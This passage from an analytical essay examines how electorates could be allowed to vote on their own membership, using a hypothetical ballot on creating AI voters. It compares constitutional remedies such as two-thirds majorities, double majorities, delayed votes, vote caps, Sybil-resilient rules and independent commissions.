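AI agents can also influence the result without having a vote. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 746 people helped develop a budget for AI safety in three ways. They joined a discussion with AI agents, had an agent represent them in a discussion among agents, or gave their views to a single AI that reasoned alone. They liked the direct discussion best and the single AI least. Their policy views changed significantly, more so in direct discussion than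 when an agent represented them. L leads P by only ten million votes among humans, so L would lose if such discussions persuaded just over five million people to switch to P.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) proposes using AI to make such discussions easier while leaving the choice to people. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that AI summaries of public opinion should be advisory, never binding, partly because people could gradually lose power. It recalls Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. A country that chose P could end up in much the same position even with no AI voters. Some people might welcome this. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* cites a 2019 survey of 2,576 people in eight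 European countries, in which a quarter favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country.

### The closest published applications

Our search, which was not exhaustive, found no paper that applies outcome-dependent electorates to AI governance. The closest is the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, which concerns AI systems designed to follow the combined values of a society. It argues that designers can rig how they combine those values while appearing to defer to the public, as authoritarian governments do with sham elections. It also says that other people might change the society itself, for example through fertility policy or genocide.

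The paper proposes using ethics to judge which manipulations are good or bad, and governance to promote the good ones. Creating AI voters could change a society's values much faster than fertility policy could. Whether it would be a bad manipulation depends partly on whether those voters had a claim to take part or somebody created them to win a vote.

*Propose or Vote* (2025) includes an AI voter in a model where each person chooses either to propose a policy or to vote on other people's proposals. If the number of people is even, the rules add a machine with an opinion drawn from a set range, because an odd number helps guarantee a unique result. Whether the AI is added depends on the number of people, not on which policy wins.

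### Letting humans decide first

One conclusion from the ballot is that humans should decide before they create any AI voters. If they choose P, the same 100 million people can still choose L or U later. If they choose L and the AI voters all want more AI voters, only 45 million of the 130 million voters would support going back to P. Under U, only 75 million of the 300 million would. Humans who regretted either programme couldn't undo it by majority vote.

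*Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* suggests an approach of this kind. Society would ban the creation of digital minds for now but set conditions for lifting the ban. These could include democratic support for an alternative, institutions that protect digital minds' basic interests, and endorsement through deliberation about civilisation's future. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* adds that digital minds may take few resources to copy but many to protect, so a state that promised to protect them could accept only a limited number. Someone who thinks AI systems deserve votes might therefore still prefer L to U.

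The strength of the case for P depends on what would happen to the AI systems that didn't get a vote. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* distinguishes preventing the creation of digital minds, protecting their basic interests, and integrating them into society, which could include giving them the vote. P rules out AI voters but is compatible with either prevention or protection. If the country chose prevention, the 200 million would never exist, like the additional people on the island, and it would be hard to say whom P had excluded. If they existed and worked without votes, they would be much more like the villagers, and P would deny a vote to two thirds of the country's minds.

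### Keeping power in the same hands

Deciding first also lets humans keep the vote to themselves indefinitely. Swiss men kept the vote from women this way for decades. If humans expect L to lead to U every time the question comes up, P will win every time, even though most of them would like some AI voters. A provisional ban has the same weakness if ending it requires democratic support and only humans can vote, because the people who benefit from the ban decide when it ends.

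Humans also cannot justify excluding the AI voters by their opinions alone, because 25 million humans have the same ranking. Lageschulte and Nishimura define an Overton franchise election, in which an electorate must include everyone in the population whose opinions fall within the range its members already cover. If the AI systems were part of the population and every opinion lay on the line from P to U, this rule would require the country to give every AI system the vote. Humans would need another reason to exclude them, such as doubts about their interests or independence.

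It also matters which humans would keep power. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a small number of people currently make many of the most important choices in AI development. P would prevent developers from gaining votes through their systems, but it wouldn't give the other 100 million humans control over those choices. Creating AI voters could even strengthen the developers' position if developers could set those voters' preferences.

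## Rules that limit a vote's power to choose its own electorate

Constitutions often make some decisions harder to take or reverse than others. Several such rules could restrain a majority that wants to choose future voters, but none can resolve the reservoir case, where each outcome creates an electorate that prefers the other. A rule can stop the town from alternating between the two outcomes, but only by leaving some majority with a result it doesn't want.

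### Two-thirds majorities

The simplest remedy is to require two thirds of the votes for any change in membership. The 60 of 100 townspeople who want the reservoir then can't annex the village. If the merger had already happened, the 90 of 150 voters who want to undo it would also fall short, with 60 per cent, so the existing arrangement stays in place in both cases.

This protection fails if there are enough newcomers. Suppose 70 of the 100 townspeople want to annex a village with 200 residents, all of whom object. The annexation passes with 70 per cent of the vote, and the enlarged town then reverses it with nearly 77 per cent.

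On the AI ballot, a two-thirds rule would keep the country at P, with no AI voters, although 55 per cent of humans prefer the limited programme, L. If the country adopted the rule after choosing L, the rule would delay the larger programme, U, but not prevent it. U needs more than 50 million AI voters to beat L by a simple majority, and 125 million to win two thirds of the vote. If the number of AI voters under L grew from 30 million by 10 per cent a year, it would pass 50 million in the sixth year and reach 125 million in the fifteenth. If it doubled every month, it would pass 50 million in about three weeks and reach 125 million in about two months.

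### Can a voting rule survive its own vote?

A voting threshold offers no protection if a smaller majority can abolish it. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson 2000) studies which thresholds would last if a group used each one to decide whether to keep it. A rule s requires at least s of n voters to approve a change. The rule is self-stable if there is no other threshold that at least s voters prefer to it.

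In their model, voters choose a threshold before they know which proposals will come up. Voter i expects to support a proposed change with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and wants to be on the winning side as often as possible. The choice between a threshold of s votes and one of s + 1 matters only when exactly s people support a change, because it would then pass under the lower threshold and fail under the higher one. A voter therefore prefers the higher threshold if, in those cases, she is more likely to oppose the change than to support it.

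Some groups have no self-stable rule. Suppose a club has five members who will vote on future applicants. Members 1, 2 and 3 each expect to support two thirds of them, member 4 half, and member 5 one third. (The numbers are invented.) When exactly two members support an applicant, each of the first three has about a 51 per cent chance of being one of them, so all three would rather require two votes than three. The same calculation for the other thresholds gives this table:

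| Votes needed | Rival threshold | Members who prefer the rival | Votes needed to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | All five | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 and 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | All five | 5 |

Whatever threshold the club chose, its members would vote to replace it if the same threshold governed changes to the rule. Barberà and Jackson show that this problem is robust, although by a measure they define it affects fewer than half of all possible societies. They propose using one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing the rules. The club could require three votes to admit an applicant and four to change that threshold. The three-vote threshold would then last, because only three members want to lower it and only one wants to raise it.

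Any group can have a stable pair of voting rules by using simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changing that rule. Simple majority puts as many voters as possible on the winning side, so no other threshold could be better for everyone, as a unanimous change would require.

Barberà and Jackson give club admission as an example of a decision their model covers, but the voters in the model never change. In a real club, each successful applicant gets a vote. If changing the threshold required four fifths of the votes, the three of the five members who want to lower it could admit five newcomers who agreed with them, then lower it with eight votes out of ten.

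### California's two-thirds rule

A simple majority can weaken a higher threshold, as happened in California. The state's constitution required two thirds of local voters to approve bonds for school buildings. In 2000 voters rejected Proposition 26, which would have lowered the requirement to a simple majority, according to its *Proposition Summary* (2000). Later that year they passed Proposition 39, which lowered it to 55 per cent. According to the California State Treasurer's *Proposition 39 (2000), School Facilities Local Vote Act of 2000*, the measure amended two articles of the state constitution and made it easier for school districts to borrow.

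Before Proposition 39, two thirds of a school district's voters had to approve a bond, but a bare majority of the state's voters could change that requirement. The proposition passed by 5,431,152 votes to 4,756,311 (*Proposition Summary*, 2000), or about 53 per cent, less than either the old threshold or the new one. A town that wanted a two-thirds rule to restrain annexations would also have to require at least a two-thirds vote to change that rule.

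In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 43, which would raise the threshold for certain local taxes from a simple majority to two thirds (L.A. Times, *Multiple California ballot measures remain undecided as vote tally continues*, 2026). In a partial count published the day after the election, 54.9 per cent had voted against it (KCLU, *California gives props a thumbs up...or down*, 2026).

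### Why a majority might limit future majorities

In 2004, the economists Matthias Messner and Mattias Polborn offered one explanation for why voters choose conservative thresholds. In their model, reforms cost money now and bring benefits later, so older voters support fewer reforms because they have less time to enjoy the benefits. People who choose a threshold for future votes know they will be older when those votes take place, so they prefer one that makes reforms harder to pass.

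Suppose voters' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 70, and a new threshold will apply to a vote in ten years. Someone who is 45 now will be 55 then, and 70 per cent of the electorate will be younger than she is. If younger people always support a reform more readily, she would like it to need 70 per cent of the vote, so that it passes only when people her age support it. For the same reason, anyone now over 35 wants a threshold above one half. Of today's voters who will still be voters then, five in eight are over 35.

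Members who expect newcomers to outvote them have a similar reason to want a high threshold. But the threshold is less fair to outsiders than to the young, because a 20-year-old whom it frustrates today will benefit from it at 60, while a villager who never gets into the town will never share in its protection against newcomers. California's voters show that people don't always prefer conservative thresholds, though their votes were about particular taxes and bonds, which makes those votes a poor test of the general theory.

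### Asking the voters before and after

A double majority, as used here, requires a change to win a majority in both the existing electorate and the one that would result. This rule blocks both annexations. In the reservoir case, the town votes yes but the enlarged town votes no. When the villagers want to join and the town doesn't want them to, the town votes no but the enlarged town votes yes.

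With two options, this rule prevents alternation, because a move from x to y requires both electorates to prefer y, and a move back requires the same two electorates to prefer x. With four or more options, a cycle can still occur, as with the four garden charters.

The rule strongly favours the status quo. If the town had already annexed the reluctant village, the villagers couldn't leave, because the original town would vote against separation by 60 to 40. The rule also doesn't guarantee newcomers a veto. If the town favours annexation by 60 to 40 and the village opposes it by 30 to 20, the enlarged town approves it by 80 to 70. Requiring separate majorities in the town and the village would protect the villagers better.

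On the AI ballot, L passes the double majority because both humans and the electorate under L prefer it to P. U can't replace P directly because humans oppose it by three to one. But once L has more than 50 million AI voters, the electorates under L and U both prefer U. U can then replace L, because the prior electorate now includes AI voters as well as the original 100 million humans.

The country could prevent this by requiring a majority of humans to approve every later change. That would give humans a permanent veto, even if nobody could say why a qualified AI voter's opinion should count for less. If AI voters had a matching veto, the country couldn't return to P either.

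### Delays and trial periods

Another option is to admit newcomers at once but delay their votes. This could solve the reading club's problem. If Dov could join but have no vote until the club closed, all three members would gain from admitting him immediately.

In the reservoir case, a ten-year delay would only postpone the reversal. The town would govern the villagers without their consent for ten years, and then they would vote to leave. On the AI ballot, if each AI voter had to wait ten years and their number grew by 10 per cent a year, the AIs entitled to vote would exceed 50 million in the sixteenth year. A delay gives officials time to learn how AI systems behave and whether they hold independent opinions. But existing voters could extend it repeatedly, because those waiting have no vote on the matter. The 75 million humans who prefer L to U would have good reason to keep extending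 it.

A trial period lets people vote again after they have seen the result. Some townspeople who opposed the merger might find they like living with the villagers. But the town has to decide in advance who will vote at the end of the trial. In the reservoir case, if preferences stay the same, a vote of the original townspeople would keep the merger, while a vote of the enlarged town would end it.

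A trial is also harder to reverse when it creates the newcomers. Villagers can go back to running their village if a merger ends, but if a trial of L ends, the country must decide what happens to 30 million AI systems that have been voters. If they all took part in the return vote, L would win easily, so the trial would probably become permanent. If only humans voted, the AI systems would have no say in whether they lost the right to vote.

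### Limiting a group's total votes

A country could instead give a new group a fixed share of seats in parliament, or limit its share of all votes. Humans prefer L to U by 75 million to 25 million, so U can win only if AI votes carry more weight than 50 million human votes, which is more than a third of the total. Any limit below a third keeps L ahead, however many AI systems anyone creates.

With a limit of 20 per cent, for example, AI voters would together count as 25 million votes. L would beat U by 75 million to 50 million even with 200 million AI voters, each of whom would have an eighth of a vote. Every additional AI voter would reduce the weight of the other AI voters, so some of them might stop wanting more. But the limit protects only a large human majority. U would win if more than 37.5 million humans supported it, even if almost 62.5 million opposed it.

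Limits might also help the villagers who want to join a town that doesn't want them. In the earlier tax example, admitting four villagers raises the town's tax from 20 euros to 35. If their four votes together counted for less than one townsperson's, the tax would stay at 20, and the townspeople would have less reason to refuse them. But a limit low enough to reassure the townspeople completely would also leave the villagers no influence on the tax.

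A limit on each owner is much easier to evade than a limit on a whole group. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. Some people propose restraining large holders through quadratic voting, which gives an account with w tokens √w votes. Someone with 10,000 tokens in one account gets 100 votes. But if it costs one token to open an account and vote with it, the same person can open 5,000 accounts, leave one token in each after paying the cost, and cast 5,000 votes.

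Bennett and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the balance in each account can prevent this when anybody can open accounts freely. Fixed fees per account make each vote more expensive, but a large holder's power still grows at least in proportion to their tokens. They also replayed 50 past votes from five organisations, including Uniswap, to see what an attacker could have done. Under quadratic voting, about $75,000 would have been enough to win a Uniswap vote with $300 million at stake. An honest holder who kept the same sum in one account would have had less than 0.5% of the votes needed.

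A law that limited each company to a million AI votes would still let one owner control a hundred million if that owner could register a hundred companies. Bennett and colleagues suggest combining such limits with other safeguards, such as a second chamber or a minimum number of verified voters.

### When one voter has many identities

Computer scientists call a fake or duplicate identity a Sybil, and a voting rule is Sybil-resilient if it still works when some voters are Sybils. One approach is to look for a rule under which duplicate votes never help. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) combines the condition that nobody gains by casting extra copies of their own ballot with the condition that nobody does worse by voting than by staying at home.

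Together these conditions mean that a duplicate ballot can never change the result. The first condition implies that the voter likes the result without the copy at least as much as the result with it. The second implies that someone with the same preferences likes the result with the copy at least as much as the result without it. Since voters in this model are never indifferent between two different results, both results must be the same.

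Such a rule can't count votes, so it has to treat the town's 60 votes for annexation and 40 against exactly like one vote for and one against. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that it can't treat the options equally either. Suppose one person wants annexation and another doesn't, and they swap opinions. The result must stay the same if the rule treats voters alike but switch if it treats options alike, and a rule that always picks one winner can't do both.

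Bonifacio and Fioravanti also describe rules that still work in more favourable conditions. Fioravanti and Jordi Massó identified these rules in 2024. When a group can choose any set of candidates, and members judge each candidate separately, it can admit everyone who gets at least one vote or only those who get every vote. *Voting for Voters* uses the first rule. A group could also leave the decision to chance unless everybody agrees. This treats the options equally, but the result could depend on a coin toss even when the vote is 99 to one.

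A less extreme approach lets duplicates count but gives the status quo extra votes to offset them. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, aim for two properties. Safety means that Sybils can't force through a change that most genuine voters, counting those who stayed at home, don't want. Liveness means that the genuine voters who turn out can make a change they all agree on, even if every Sybil votes against it.

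Let σ be the share of Sybils on the roll and μ the share of genuine voters who don't vote. Meir and colleagues prove that a rule can have both properties only if

3σ + 2μ < 1.

Suppose a roll of 1,000 contains 100 Sybils and 200 genuine voters who stay at home. Then 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7, so both properties are possible. The other 800 cast ballots, and officials add 300 votes for the status quo. A change now needs at least 551 of the 1,100 votes. Even if all 100 Sybils support it, it needs 451 of the 900 genuine voters, a majority. If all 700 genuine voters who turn out support a change, they outvote the 100 Sybils and the 300 added votes combined.

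If everyone votes, these properties are possible as long as fewer than a third of the names are Sybils, a limit that *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) also reports from earlier work. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can do better. On the AI ballot, the 30 million AI voters under L would be about 23 per cent of the roll, so the method could still work if they were all Sybils and turnout was high. Under U they would be two thirds of the roll, far too many for any rule to handle.

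### Distinct voters and rightful voters

These results assume that the genuine voters ought to decide, but don't help to identify those voters. For humans, proof-of-personhood schemes try to establish that each account belongs to a different person, for example by scanning bodies or checking social connections. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) notes that nobody has yet adopted these schemes on a large scale.

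*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that biometric checks wouldn't work for AI agents, which have no body to scan and cost almost nothing to duplicate. It suggests identifying agents by features of their models, statements from their operators or money that operators deposit. According to the paper, no current standard can guarantee that AI voters are distinct. Requiring deposits would also make it easier for the rich to obtain votes. Prussia's tax-based voting similarly favored the rich.

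Even a perfect register of distinct individuals wouldn't settle who should vote. The town can check passports and confirm that the village has 50 different residents without knowing whether they should vote on the annexation. A register of AI systems might likewise show that 1,000 running copies are separate without showing that any of them has interests, moral judgement or an independent opinion. The digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom imagine could outnumber humans and still all be distinct and deserve votes, in which case a rule that treated them as Sybils would exclude rightful voters.

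### Leaving membership to a separate body

A court or commission, rather than the existing voters, could apply the criteria for membership, hearing each case, giving reasons and allowing appeals. Swiss experience offers some support for this. A court ended the exclusion of women in Appenzell Innerrhoden, and naturalisation rates rose after elected councils took over the decisions from local citizens.

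A commission could also end the reservoir dispute by choosing one arrangement and refusing to reconsider it for twenty years. But choosing the commission's members could bring back the original problem. If voters under L elected them, a growing number of AI voters could eventually choose the people who decided whether to admit more AI voters. If only humans elected them, the commission might exclude AI systems for as long as humans wished. Long terms and published criteria would slow either group's capture of the commission.

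### Protecting people whatever the electorate decides

Rights that no ordinary majority can remove make losing a vote on membership less dangerous. If the village had a guaranteed share of its own water, annexation would threaten it less, and fewer townspeople might want the merger.

On the AI ballot, such rights could also make people more willing to accept newcomers. The supporter of L in the earlier example values L at 1, P at 0.6 and U at 0. She switches to P if she thinks the chance that L will quickly become U is above 40 per cent. If guarantees of income, property and personal safety led her to value U at 0.5, she would keep supporting L until that chance exceeded 80 per cent.

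The guarantees would have to remain in force after the electorate changes. Under U, the AI voters and the humans who agree with them would have 225 million of 300 million votes, or 75 per cent, enough to amend a constitution that requires a two-thirds majority.

A right to keep one's vote would prevent the expulsions in Lageschulte and Nishimura's examples, including the one that leaves a single voter in charge of 27 people. It would not help people who had never had a vote. It would also make mistakes harder to correct, since a country that discovered that a company controlled its AI voters couldn't take away their votes.

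### Comparing the remedies

The table compares the remedies on four tests, and none passes all four unconditionally. The first test is whether a rule always gives an answer that lasts while everyone's preferences stay the same. The second is whether it treats the options equally, including the status quo. The third is whether it stops people from winning by creating or duplicating voters, and the fourth is whether it avoids permanently shutting out rightful members.

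| Remedy | Always gives a lasting answer? | Treats options equally? | Resists manufactured voters? | Avoids permanent exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds majority | Not if there are many newcomers | No | Only for a time | No |
| Double majority | Yes with two options, not always with more | No | Not after the first group gets in | No |
| Delayed votes | No | Yes | Until the delay ends | Only if nobody can extend the delay |
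| Trial with a return vote | Only if the return vote is final | No, a change must win twice | No | No |
| Limit on a group's total votes | Only if the limit is low enough | Yes | Yes, if officials can tell the groups apart | Yes, but members have unequal votes |
| Extra votes for the status quo | Not if there are many newcomers | No | Up to a third of the roll, with full turnout | No |
| Separate body | Yes, if its decisions are final | Depends on its criteria | Only if it stays independent | Depends on its criteria |
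| Protected rights | No | No, they rule some options out | No, but they limit the harm | Only if they include a right to join |
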